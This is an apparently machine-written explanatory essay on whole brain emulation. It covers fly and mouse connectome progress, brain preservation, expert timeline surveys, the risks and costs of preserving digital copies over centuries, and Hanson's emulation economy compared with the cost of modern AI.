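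In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walked, groomed itself and fed, and said that it had uploaded a fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* noted that the brain model came from the 2024 work and that only its connection to a virtual body was new. But the company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress". According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the fly can't form memories.

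Neuroscientists objected strongly, and some accused Eon of gross misrepresentation. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks how the brain model could control the legs when the system seemed to have no nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. It also asks for signs of working memory, such as the bump of activity that tracks which way a real fly is facing. Carboncopies, which promotes brain emulation research, pointed out that the software controlling the body could be correcting the movements automatically. In that case, no one could tell what the brain model contributed.

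An experiment two weeks later showed how serious this objection is. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that researchers connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body through a small network, which they trained by trial and error until the body walked like a fly. Worms have no legs, so the skill must have come from the training. This doesn't prove that Eon's fly walks for the same reason, but it means that a lifelike walk is poor evidence that anyone has copied a brain.

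Better maps of the fly have followed. In June, *Nature* published a map of its entire nervous system. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* reports that the map shows local circuits sharing control of behaviour with the brain. A map of a male fly with 166,700 neurons came out in September. Modellers can now include a nerve cord mapped from a real fly, which removes one of the objections to Eon's fly, but they still can't include the rules of learning.

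The Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of flies and zebrafish within three to eight years. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* discloses that Philip Shiu, one of its five authors, co-wrote the Berkeley model and holds shares in Eon.

### Mice and humans

Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. The largest piece whose wiring has been mapped in detail is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2 percent of the total. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) aims to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure to scan a whole one by 2033. Eon told reporters that it would emulate a mouse by 2028. Unless someone maps the whole brain far ahead of the NIH's schedule, Eon will have to guess most of its mouse's wiring.

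The work is getting cheaper quickly, though. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain could take 17 years and cost $7–21 billion for human checking alone. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough. Such a large drop in three years is a reason to distrust confident long-range forecasts in either direction.

Computers can already run models on the scale of whole brains. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a model of a mouse's cortex with nearly ten million neurons, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of the speed of a real brain. But they guessed the wiring from a coarse MRI scan of one of the researchers, and gave each neuron only a tenth to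 a fifth as many synapses as a real one has.

Tangermann reports in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that a German team is preparing another human-scale simulation on the JUPITER supercomputer. The physicist Thomas Nowotny said that even with simulations as big as a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain". A simulation that has the right number of neurons but invented connections does not contain any person's memories.

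Researchers at the University of Warwick and elsewhere reached a similar conclusion in a review in autumn 2026. They argue that measurement limits a copy's fidelity more than computing power does, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. They suggest combining detailed maps of small regions, statistics about typical wiring elsewhere, and MRI scans of the individual. This might work well for studying epilepsy, but a copy of the schoolteacher made this way would have typical wiring wherever nobody had measured hers, so it would drift towards the average person, as replicas do.

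In November 2026, Stanford University announced plans to build a digital twin of the human brain and train it on data collected over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. A model trained this way could predict brain activity well without containing any particular person's wiring. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic too, because their builders will have to pool data from many brains.

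### Keeping the brain until someone can scan it

People who die before anyone can emulate them could have their brains preserved. In cryopreservation, technicians fill the tissue with a kind of antifreeze and cool it to a temperature at which almost nothing changes. In aldehyde fixation, they pump in a chemical that stops decay by linking proteins together. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation does both, and in laboratory animals it has kept the brain's wiring intact. Fixation probably rules out bringing the same tissue back to life, but an emulation needs only the information stored in it.

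Long-term memory seems able to survive a complete stop in the brain's electrical activity. In some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient until this activity ceases, and patients routinely recover after half an hour in this state. *Structural brain preservation*, a review of the field, cites this as evidence that memory depends on structure and not on continuous activity. Worms have also kept learned behaviour after cryopreservation and revival, though *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, co-written by one of the original experimenters, notes that nobody has independently replicated the result.

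Preservation is much harder to do well after an ordinary death. Technicians have to wait until a doctor declares the patient dead, but cells start to deteriorate when blood stops flowing, and clots can keep the chemicals from reaching parts of the brain. Technicians have preserved several hundred people worldwide, and thousands more have signed up, but roughly sixty million people die every year, so nearly everyone who dies now loses any chance of emulation.

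### What neuroscientists and doctors think

The best evidence of expert opinion is *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), a survey of 312 neuroscientists carried out between August and October 2024. The researchers invited specialists in the physical basis of memory and people who had presented at a computational neuroscience conference. About 70 percent of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in neural connections and their strengths. Respondents disagreed about how detailed a scan would need to be.

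The researchers asked how likely it was that someone could, in theory, build an emulation with the original's long-term memories from an ideally preserved brain. The median answer was 40 percent, rising to 62 percent if scientists had also recorded that person's brain cells in detail during life. Nobody can make such recordings across a human brain, so 40 percent is the relevant figure for someone like the schoolteacher, and it already assumes ideal preservation.

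On the easier question of whether such a brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories, the median answer was 41 percent, but answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent. The median was 30 percent among memory specialists and 50 percent among the others, though there were so few specialists that the difference could be due to chance.

Respondents also gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of three species. The medians were:

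| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These years are less precise than they look, because respondents chose from a list with no option between 2095 and 2125. Only 12 percent of the specialists and 7 percent of the conference group replied to the invitation. But the email did not mention emulation, so enthusiasts are less likely to have dominated the replies.

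The same researchers surveyed 334 American doctors in October 2025 for *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026). The doctors considered a patient whose brain was preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest and was intact down to the synapses. Their median estimate was a 25.5 percent chance that enough memory and personality remained for revival to be possible someday, by any method. Few doctors study how brains store memories, so this is weaker evidence than the neuroscientists' 40 percent.

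Their views on practice may matter more, because doctors influence how well technicians can preserve a brain. About 71 percent would let a dying patient have an anti-clotting drug purely to improve preservation. For patients who had chosen assisted dying, 44 percent thought it should be legal to start preservation after the patient lost consciousness but before the heart stopped, and 29 percent disagreed. Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons are weirdly optimistic about cryonics for life extension, survey finds* notes that the survey's three authors all work in cryonics. The figures they published are not especially favorable to cryonics, but the scenarios assume much better preservation than most patients would get.

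### How much AI could shorten the wait

Other forecasts put human emulation much earlier than 2125. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) ran a computer model many times with randomly varied assumptions. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives his median as 2064. Schons's optimistic estimate in 2026 was the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, though he said it could take 20 to 50 years longer.

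The forecasts differ partly because they are for different things. The neuroscientists estimated when a copy's responses would be indistinguishable from those of the particular brain it copied. Schons estimated when there would be a convincing model of a human brain in general, without any individual's memories. In the LessWrong memo's interpretation, his forecast is for a frozen model, one that cannot learn. An emulation of a particular dead person that could also learn would presumably come later.

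The memo's own forecast starts from AGI, which its author expects within twenty years and probably within five to ten. AGI could design the experiments, write the simulation software and check the tracing, but it couldn't make cells grow much faster. The memo therefore estimates how long the physical steps would take even with unlimited intelligence:

- **Finding the rules, 3 to 12 months.** Laboratory neurons need one to three months to mature, and researchers need at least two batches, one to derive the rules and another to check them.
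- **Testing on mice, 2 to 4 months.** Technicians have to scan at least one mouse brain, run it and compare its behaviour with the original's. Any mistake costs further weeks or months.
- **Scanning the human brain, 2 to 4 months.** The chemical preparation alone takes several weeks, however many microscopes are waiting.

Each step mostly depends on the one before, so together they would take 7 to 20 months. The memo concludes that emulation would probably take at least a year after AGI and could take several, and that the fastest schedule would need about $10 billion of equipment. If its author is also right about AGI, someone could emulate a human brain before 2040, decades before the median neuroscientist thought there would be even a 10 percent chance of it.

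Schons agrees that the bottlenecks are physical but doubts that AI will speed up a process with dozens of interdependent steps. He also warns that a faithful model might need hundreds of kinds of molecular measurement. But the cells themselves account for only months of the delay he describes. Much of it comes from scarce money and from skills that take people years to learn, and AGI might ease both constraints.

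The memo's figures are best read as a minimum, since they leave little room for surprises. Testing could take especially long. Researchers could train some mice to turn left for food and others to turn right, then preserve, scan and emulate them. Someone who doesn't know how each mouse was trained would then watch which way the emulations turn. This would show within months whether memories survive the process, but testing whether a copy stays sane for ten years would take at least two years, because the memo estimates that emulations could run at up to about five times human speed. A few years to two decades after AGI seems a more realistic guess than one year, provided someone is willing to pay.

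Most of these estimates predate much of the recent progress in AI. The neuroscientists answered in autumn 2024, in a survey that had no questions about AI progress. Faster AI is a reason to move the estimated dates earlier, but less of a reason to change the 40 percent estimate, because the neuroscientists' doubts about whether a preserved brain holds enough information are mostly about biology.

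Emulations will probably not be the first conscious software, if software can be conscious at all. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers, professional forecasters and specialists in digital minds, which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave brain simulations an 88 percent chance of being capable of experience in principle, compared with 70 percent for machine-learning systems such as language models. The median estimates for which kind would come first were 50 percent for machine learning and 15 percent for brain simulations, with 20 percent for nobody ever creating a digital mind.

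The 15 percent covers only the case where a brain simulation arrives first, so it does not estimate whether emulation will ever happen. The respondents' comments were mostly about timing. They mentioned the Human Brain Project, a large European programme that failed to meet its ambitious goals, and noted that machine-learning systems already exist. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

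For the schoolteacher, the main difference between 2040 and 2125 is how long somebody has to look after her brain. It would need to stay intact for ten years if the date is 2040, and some of the people who knew her could still be alive to meet the copy. If the date is 2125, her brain would need to last ninety-five years, and everyone who promised to take care of it would die in that time.

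## What would keep a copy in existence for centuries?

The schoolteacher's preserved brain is a single object, so one bad accident would destroy it. If its keepers have a 1 percent chance of losing it each year, it has a 90 percent chance of lasting from 2030 to 2040 but only a 38 percent chance of lasting until 2125. Her email, or a finished scan, is easier to protect because anyone can copy a file exactly and keep the copies in different places. But each copy is stored on a machine that will wear out, and somebody has to keep paying for the storage.

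### How archives lose files, and how they avoid it

Librarians and archivists have worked on this problem for decades. In *Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems* (2005), Rosenthal, Robertson and colleagues listed thirteen threats to stored data, from failing disks to bankrupt owners. They had built LOCKSS, a system in which many libraries each keep a copy of the same journals.

Disks fail, and they make small errors. By the manufacturer's figures, a cheap 200-gigabyte disk in 2005 had a 7 percent chance of failing within five years, and about one in every 62 attempts to read the whole disk would hit an error that the drive could not correct. At that error rate, reading a 4-petabyte snapshot of an emulation once would produce about 320 errors. These would hardly matter in a plain list of synapse strengths, but in a compressed or encrypted file a single error can make a whole block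 unreadable.

Archives therefore keep several copies and check them regularly. They usually do this with a digest, a short number that software calculates from the file. If the file changes, the digest almost certainly changes too, so an auditor can recalculate it and compare it with the stored one. But the stored digest can become corrupted, and mathematicians eventually find ways to forge digests. LOCKSS libraries instead compare their copies with one another, and a library whose copy differs from most of the others repairs it from theirs. An attacker would have to alter most of the copies within a short time. Regular checks matter because people rarely open archived files. If the teacher's descendants consulted her replica only at weddings, it could be damaged for years before anyone noticed.

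Old formats are a different problem, because even an undamaged file is useless if nothing can read it. The Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England, is still legible after more than nine hundred years. In 1986 the BBC published a modern version on laser discs, and by about 2000 hardly anyone had a machine that could play them. Archivists can convert old files to new formats, or run the old software on a program that imitates the old computer. Conversion might lose a document's fonts, and converting a digital copy of a person might subtly alter the person. Archives that convert files generally keep the originals as well, which seems even more important for a mind.

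A replica may also depend on a language model that an outside supplier can retire. Fortune (2024) reported that the replicas sold by one company, Eternos, relied partly on other companies' models. When a supplier retires a model, the replica either stops working or moves to a different model, which will fill the gaps in the person's records with different guesses. Rosenthal and colleagues warned in 2005 that closed software leaves data "hostage to the vendor's survival". A careful family would keep the person's letters and recordings in common formats, along with a language model they were free to run themselves.

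The encryption that protects the teacher's diary from strangers also locks out her children if only she had the password. The OpenID Foundation's *Why digital estates need standards, and why we need them now* calls for platforms to let people formally delegate access instead of sharing passwords. The owner of a file that has to last centuries could also split the key among, say, five people, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Any three of the pieces can rebuild the key, but any two reveal nothing about it.

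People probably destroy more archived data than machines do. David Rosenthal asked the staff of large data centres what causes losses, and they blamed operators' mistakes, attackers, money trouble and failing organisations, according to Free Government Information's *Biggest Causes of Loss of Digitial Information?*. Archivists often rank human error first, as Wheatley (2022) notes in *A Risk Driven Approach to Bitstream Preservation*, and they worry almost as much about ransomware. In 2024 the Australian pension fund UniSuper lost both of its copies in Google's cloud when its whole subscription was deleted. It recovered most of the data from a third copy with another provider.

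Keeping copies far apart guards against fire and war, which can destroy every copy held in one building. In 1922, during the Irish Civil War, an explosion and fire at the Four Courts in Dublin destroyed most of seven centuries of Irish public records. In September 2025, a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, which had no outside backup.

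### Two calculations

Suppose that an archive keeps three copies of a snapshot. Each has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, and staff replace any failed copy at the end of the year. (The 2005 disk's 7 percent over five years works out at about 1.4 percent a year, so this is realistic.) The archive loses the snapshot only if all three fail in the same year:

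0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

That is one chance in a million. Over a thousand years it comes to about 0.1 percent.

Now suppose that the archive itself has a 1 percent chance of closing each year, and that nobody takes over its files when it does. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 0.004 percent.

The yearly risk is 1 percent in both cases. The results differ so much because someone replaces the disks and nobody replaces the archive. Adding archives doesn't solve this. If three archives each hold a copy and no one replaces any that close, the chance that at least one copy survives a thousand years is still only about 0.013 percent.

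The first calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently, which they often do not. Let p be each copy's yearly chance of failing alone, and c the yearly chance of an event that destroys all three at once. The chance of losing everything in a year is then roughly

p³ + c

With p at 1 percent, p³ is one in a million, so c matters more unless it is even smaller than that.

| Arrangement | Survives 200 years | Survives 1,000 years |
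|---|---|---|
| Three independent copies, repaired every year | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| Three independent copies, repaired every ten years | 98% | 92% |
| Three copies, repaired every year, with a 0.1% yearly chance of losing all at once | 82% | 37% |
| Three archives that nobody replaces | 35% | 0.01% |
| One archive that nobody replaces | 13% | 0.004% |

Making the disks ten times as reliable would not change the 37 percent figure. To raise it, the archive would have to reduce the risk of shared disasters, such as a bug in software that every copy uses, a stolen administrator's password, a war, or a law that requires deletion. Rosenthal and colleagues warn that even small correlations between failures can make estimates of reliability "wildly optimistic". They add that one failure tends to cause another, because operators make more mistakes in a crisis.

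The standard defence against loss is to vary how the copies are kept as much as possible, including their location, software, staff and funding. In 2005 at least six libraries, and sometimes eighty or more, held each item in the LOCKSS preservation system, and each library paid for and ran its own machine. Britain's National Archives keeps two copies in the cloud and a third on its own site.

The same approach can work for institutions. If three archives in different countries agree that whenever one closes, the other two will find a replacement within a year, then archives become as replaceable as disks, and the 99.9 percent figure applies to them too. The real figure would probably be lower, because the archives would share a world economy and could all lose interest for the same reason. Even so, such an agreement would do far more to preserve the teacher's copy than better hardware would.

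### What happened to the companies

Companies that promise to preserve people's memories have failed much faster than 1 percent a year. The website The Digital Beyond began listing online memorial and digital estate services in 2009. Its *RIP Digital Legacy Startups* reports that when the editors checked the list some time after November 2013, 26 of the 61 companies were gone, including three bought by competitors. If that took about five years, around 10 percent disappeared each year. At that rate, a company has about a 0.003 percent chance of lasting a century.

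Kiel (2023), in *The rise and fall of online immortality services*, studied 46 such services and interviewed twenty founders. So many of the services went offline that preserving a record of them became part of the project.

Recent replica companies have had similar trouble. Vlahos, who made the Dadbot, helped found HereAfter in 2019 to offer other families something like it. Customers could pay monthly or pay $199.99 once, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). In July 2026 news spread that HereAfter was closing. In *It's time for us to say goodbye*, HereAfter tells customers to email the company if they want their recordings. Further down the same web page, it still promises to save stories for relatives to hear "right away or years in the future".

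Customers who see the notice in time may lose little, because HereAfter only played back recordings, and other software could search the same files. The people most at risk of losing the recordings are those who don't know there are any to ask for, such as a grandchild who was supposed to hear the stories at eighteen.

A company that keeps digital copies of people can survive but lose interest in keeping them. StoryFile, which makes interactive videos of people, filed for bankruptcy protection in May 2024. Westfair Online reported that it declared $1.5 million in assets and $10.5 million in liabilities, including $150,000 owed in refunds. Its chief executive said the company was building a backup system so that families could reach their material if it failed. A creditor, Key 7, bought the assets in early 2025, and the service continued. The buyer's plans, announced in StoryFile (2025), featured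 businesses and institutions prominently. Eternos has also moved away from bereaved families. Renamed Uare.ai, it now markets mainly to living professionals who want to sell their knowledge through an AI version of themselves.

There are better ways to close a service. Rhizome, an American arts organisation, had run Conifer, a service for archiving web pages, since 2016. In its *Announcement to Conifer Users* (2025), Rhizome gave six months' notice and promised that existing collections would stay accessible. By May 2026 it had stopped subscriptions and refunded customers for unused time, according to *Conifer Twilight* (2026). It planned to replace the platform in June with a small program through which people could leave their collections with Rhizome, move them to another service, host them themselves or delete them. Rhizome could offer this partly because it was not going out of business.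 A bankrupt start-up has creditors to pay and few staff left, so it would need to have arranged and funded such a closure in advance.

### The profiles of the dead

Most people never pay a company to preserve them, but they still leave a great deal of material on social networks. Öhman and Watson (2019), in *Are the dead taking over Facebook?*, projected how many of Facebook's users would die by 2100 by applying United Nations mortality data to the ages and nationalities of users in 2018. If nobody had joined after 2018, at least 1.4 billion users would die before 2100. According to Live Science's *Facebook Will Be Littered with More 'Zombie' Profiles Than Living Ones*, more than 500 million of them would be dead by 2060, and the dead would outnumber the living by about 2070. If Facebook had instead kept growing by 13 percent a year until it ran out of people to sign up, the number of users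 who died before 2100 would exceed 4.9 billion.

ScienceAlert reported that Öhman and Watson thought the lower scenario unlikely. They were right, because Facebook kept growing and passed three billion monthly users in 2023. But it has grown by much less than the 13 percent a year assumed in the higher scenario, so the outcome will probably fall between the two.

These are numbers of dead users, whose profiles will last only as long as Facebook or a successor keeps them. Storage costs money, and companies tend to delete what no longer earns any, as the photo site Flickr has already done, according to Domus' *It is time to think about our digital afterlife* (2024). When Facebook learns that a user has died, it either turns the profile into a memorial or deletes it, as Gach's *How to Delete the Dead* (2021) describes. Even a surviving profile is often poor material for a copy. A few hundred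 holiday photos and birthday greetings would support only a crude replica, and private messages would be much more useful for making a good one.

### What storage costs

An emulation's state would take up roughly 3 to 5 petabytes. A petabyte is a thousand terabytes, and ordinary cloud storage costs about $20 per terabyte a month, so keeping 4 petabytes costs

4,000 × $20 × 12 = $960,000 a year

To pay $960,000 a year forever from investments that earn 3 percent a year above inflation, someone would have to set aside $32 million ($960,000 ÷ 0.03).

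That assumes that storage never gets cheaper. If the price falls by a fraction g each year and investments earn r, the sum needed for a first-year bill of C is

E = C ÷ (r + g)

This comes to $12 million if prices fall 5 percent a year, and $5.3 million if they fall 15 percent a year. A terabyte of cheap disk cost about $570 in 2005 and roughly $20 by the mid-2020s, an average fall of about 15 percent a year. But most of the drop came in the first decade, so 5 percent is the safer assumption. At that rate, the yearly bill would be less than $6,000 after a century.

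Cloud companies already offer cheaper storage, at about $1 per terabyte a month, for data that customers almost never read. This suits a snapshot that nobody is running. At that price, the endowment would be $1.6 million even if prices never fell again. Keeping three copies with three companies would require $4.8 million, and staff and regular checks would cost extra.

Storing the raw scan of a whole human brain would cost $2.4 billion a year at $20 a terabyte a month. The images would take up about 10²¹ bytes, which is still 10 million terabytes after hundredfold compression. The owners would be tempted to keep only the wiring diagram extracted from the images and delete the rest, but later engineers could then never reanalyze the scan with better tools.

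A behavioural replica costs little to store. The transcripts behind the Dadbot would take up roughly half a megabyte, which would cost about a hundredth of a cent a year at the same rate of $20 per terabyte per month. A hundred hours of good video might take up 200 gigabytes and cost $48 a year. A large language model to run the replica might need another terabyte, at $240 a year, but thousands of families could share one model.

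So if the teacher's replica disappears, the cause will probably be an expired credit card, or the death of a granddaughter who knew about the account and told no one, rather than the cost of storage. Later generations never agreed to look after such copies and may find them a burden, according to an essay from the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. Someone who inherited copies of all sixteen great-great-grandparents might reasonably keep only the two most interesting.

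### Custodians that lasted

Cryonics organisations have the most direct experience of looking after people who cannot pay for themselves. In 1967 technicians in California froze the body of James Bedford, a retired psychology professor. Others were frozen after him, and their relatives usually paid for the liquid nitrogen year by year. In the 1970s the head of the Cryonics Society of California ran out of money and stopped refilling the containers in a cemetery vault at Chatsworth, and nine bodies thawed. Of everyone frozen before 1973, only Bedford is still preserved. His family moved him from company to company and for a time looked after him themselves, before the Alcor foundation took him in.

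Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, founded in 1972 and 1976, collect the money at the start, often through life insurance, and live partly on the investment income. Both are still operating after about fifty years. Paying in advance was not enough by itself for HereAfter's customers, who paid $199.99. Somebody also has to set the money aside where the organisation can't spend it on something else. Alcor has kept its patient-care money in a separate trust since 1997.

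Money set aside for a purpose can last for centuries. When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent to young tradesmen and allowed to grow for two hundred years. By 1990 Boston's fund held about $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million. Tradesmen had long since stopped wanting the loans, and the managers had found other uses for the money.

Very old archives have survived too, though rarely intact. Napoleon's officials took the papal archives from Rome to Paris in 1810. After his fall, the Pope's agents sold thousands of volumes as waste paper because bringing everything home would cost too much. The archives that survive can make survival look more likely than it is, because those that vanished completely often left no record.

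The closest historical parallel to an endowed digital copy is probably the chantry. Wealthy people in medieval England left land to pay priests to say masses for their souls forever, and some of these arrangements lasted more than two centuries. In 1547 Parliament declared the practice superstitious and dissolved over two thousand chantries and similar foundations, and the Crown took their property, even though the money had not run out and in many places the priests were still saying the masses. Henry VI and the Archbishop of Canterbury had founded All Souls College in Oxford in 1438, partly so that its fellows would pray for the dead of the French wars. The college kept its land because it was also a place of study. An archive that does something useful for the living may protect the teacher's copy better than one whose only purpose is to keep it.

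## Who would pay for human copies once AI does the work more cheaply?

A copy could cover its own costs by working. In *The Age of Em*, copies of people do nearly all the world's work, and firms keep making more because each one earns at least what it costs to run. The reasoning is strong given its assumptions, but one of them is that no cheaper AI is available.

### An economy of copied workers

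In 1994, Hanson imagined a contract lawyer who exists as an upload. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't mind whether there are more people like her, so she agrees if the copy would find its life worth living, which depends mainly on whether its wages would cover its costs. The copy can borrow to buy its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. She has the same reason to agree to a second copy, and to a thousandth. Each new lawyer lowers the going rate for contracts a little, and she stops only when the pay has fallen to the least she would accept. Even if other uploaded lawyers refuse to copy themselves, copies of one willing lawyer can fill the whole market.

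Human populations grow slowly because a child takes twenty years to become a worker. According to Angle Journal's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), a population of emulations could grow as fast as factories could build hardware for it. Hanson calls the resulting low wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that growing populations push wages down to subsistence. The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague and critic, notes on Econlib that this theory has failed for biological humans for centuries but agrees that it would apply to minds that people can copy like software.

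Hanson described the wage as a sum in an interview for Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans?*. In symbols:

w = H + T/n + e

Here w is the hourly wage and H is the hourly cost of renting and running the hardware. T is the cost of training one worker divided by the hours each copy then works, and n is the number of trained copies. e is the extra pay needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. If training costs $200,000 and 10,000 copies then work 2,000 hours each, training adds one cent to the hourly wage, so nearly all of the cost is hardware.

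Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to about four times hardware costs or less once a thousand scanned people compete for jobs and engineers have found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds. Most of the money would go to copies of the thousand most productive originals, who would be about as exceptional as today's Olympic gold medallists.

The schoolteacher would probably have no job even in Hanson's world. A thousand originals from a population of eight billion is one person in eight million. She may have been excellent at her work, but a school that can hire as many copies of the world's best teacher as it likes has little reason to hire a copy of her.

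### The premise that AI is hard

The lawyer finds work only because no other software can draft contracts as well as she does. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson says the date of the first emulation isn't central to his argument. The first emulation could be centuries away, as long as it comes before human-level AI made by the usual methods.

Hanson had informal evidence that human-level AI would be slow to arrive. Experienced AI researchers told him that in twenty years their own specialities had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability. At that rate, Hanson said in a talk, getting there would take two to four centuries. The blogger Scott Alexander objected, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, that formal surveys of AI researchers gave typical estimates of less than fifty years, and that Hanson had not asked any neuroscientists when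 emulation would arrive. He added that engineers usually build a machine for a task long before they can copy the biology, as the Wright brothers did with an aeroplane that didn't flap its wings.

Hanson expected firms to copy people for mental work before AI could do it. In 2026, AI systems draft contracts, write software and do much of the rest of that work, while nobody can emulate a worm. Forecasters already thought his sequence very unlikely. In December 2024, the Metaculus question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route*, which is about human-level digital intelligence, had an estimate of 1.5 percent, based on 429 forecasters. That estimate doesn't cover whether emulations will arrive later.

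Hanson had given his analysis at least a 5 percent chance of being a useful guide to the future. After the book came out, he raised this to 80 percent in Overcoming Bias' *Why Age of Em Will Happen*. He argued that an old technology often survives alongside a new one when its uses are varied, as wood has alongside steel, and that mental work is extremely varied. Human brains lose jobs to software partly because they run on biological hardware that barely improves. Emulations would run on the same chips as other software, so he expected them to win many of those jobs back. He wrote that his scenario would still be relevant if emulations earned only 10 percent of world income.

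He allowed that the argument would be in trouble if a single team suddenly invented AGI, which he thought very unlikely. But AI has become general anyway. Several companies got there in steps, largely by training bigger models on more data. One model now handles contracts, code and medical questions, so variety does less to protect an older technology from it.

### Caplan's objections

Caplan accepted the technology for the sake of argument but attacked the social science. In June 2016 he published ten criticisms on Econlib. One was that Hanson predicts how emulations will live by analogy with people in general, yet says firms will copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan expected firms to pick the most "robot-like" people, such as humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. If so, he said, at least 90 percent of the book's details were wrong, as Hanson quotes him in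 Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, and Caplan judged them 80 percent wrong. Hanson went through the details of Caplan's assessment and counted 63 percent, according to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*.

Caplan also thought the copies would be slaves. Employers usually can't tell how much a worker is capable of, but in another Econlib (2016) post he described how copying would let them find out. An employer could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see how much they got done, and then threaten every later copy with pain unless it did as much.

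In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that threats of pain seem useful only for routine physical labour. He thinks the best analogy for emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive, and nobody believes that torture would make them more productive in the long run. *The Age of Em* adds that owning a worker who earns barely more than the hardware costs would bring little profit. Hanson also replied that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first originals would have to volunteer and would do so only if they expected good treatment. This is a fair point about living people, but someone whose brain has been in storage since 2030 cannot bargain over how their copy will be treated.

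Hanson and Caplan also disagreed about growth. Hanson assumed an economy that doubles every month. Caplan thought zoning rules alone might prevent this, and said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. Hanson answered that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. Growth matters to a copy with no job mainly because it affects how rich the copy's possible supporters will be.

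Caplan's point about robot-like workers looks stronger now than in 2016. If employers want tireless, obedient staff with no private life, an AI company can supply them without scanning anybody.

### What one emulation costs to run

An emulation has to keep its whole state in fast memory while it runs. Including what it needs for learning, the state comes to about 3.5 petabytes. If engineers could discard the weakest half of the synapses, which nobody has yet shown to be safe, about 1.75 petabytes would remain. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so one emulation would occupy roughly 20,000 of them. About 5,000 could do the calculations, and the rest would be there for their memory. Renting an H100 costs around $2 an hour:

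20,000 × $2 = $40,000 an hour

With different assumptions about how far engineers can shrink the state, the figure ranges from $20,000 to $80,000.

A senior professional costs an employer about $200 an hour. An emulation could probably think at one to five times human speed, so the work a person does in an hour would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, or 40 to 200 times as much. A leading AI model can write a 2,000-word briefing for a few cents, while an emulation would need several hours and cost roughly a million times as much. The 20,000 chips needed to run one emulation could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once.

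Cheaper chips would not close the cost gap between emulations and AI, because they would cut both costs by the same proportion. To close it, engineers would have to improve the efficiency of emulations faster than AI companies improve their models.

Emulations might become cheaper through compression, which means training a smaller neural network to behave as the emulation does. Large savings seem possible, because by a common estimate, matching what a brain can do takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second, several hundred times fewer than a detailed emulation needs. If compression cut costs a thousandfold, the cost of the emulated lawyer would fall from $40,000 an hour to $40, less than human lawyers charge.

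Even a compressed copy of a person would be unlikely to undercut AI on price. Human brains evolved from slow cells and had to fit inside a skull, and a large part of the brain handles things like balance and breathing, which don't help with work on contracts. A faithful compression has to preserve many of the brain's quirks because they are part of what makes it a copy of that person, while the designers of an AI model can drop anything that doesn't help with the work.

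Compression may also lose what makes her a particular person. A network could probably learn to match her next few seconds of behaviour, but it might need examples from a full emulation that had lived through several years to learn how her opinions change over that time. At $40,000 an hour, running that emulation for a year would cost about $350 million.

Less productive workers can usually still find work, because the more productive ones can't do everything, but nothing guarantees that it pays enough to live on. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that if some essential input is scarce and investment can't quickly provide more of it, a large influx of AI labour could push human wages below what keeps a person alive. An emulation would have to earn the rent on its chips to keep running, and their owner can always rent them to an AI company instead.

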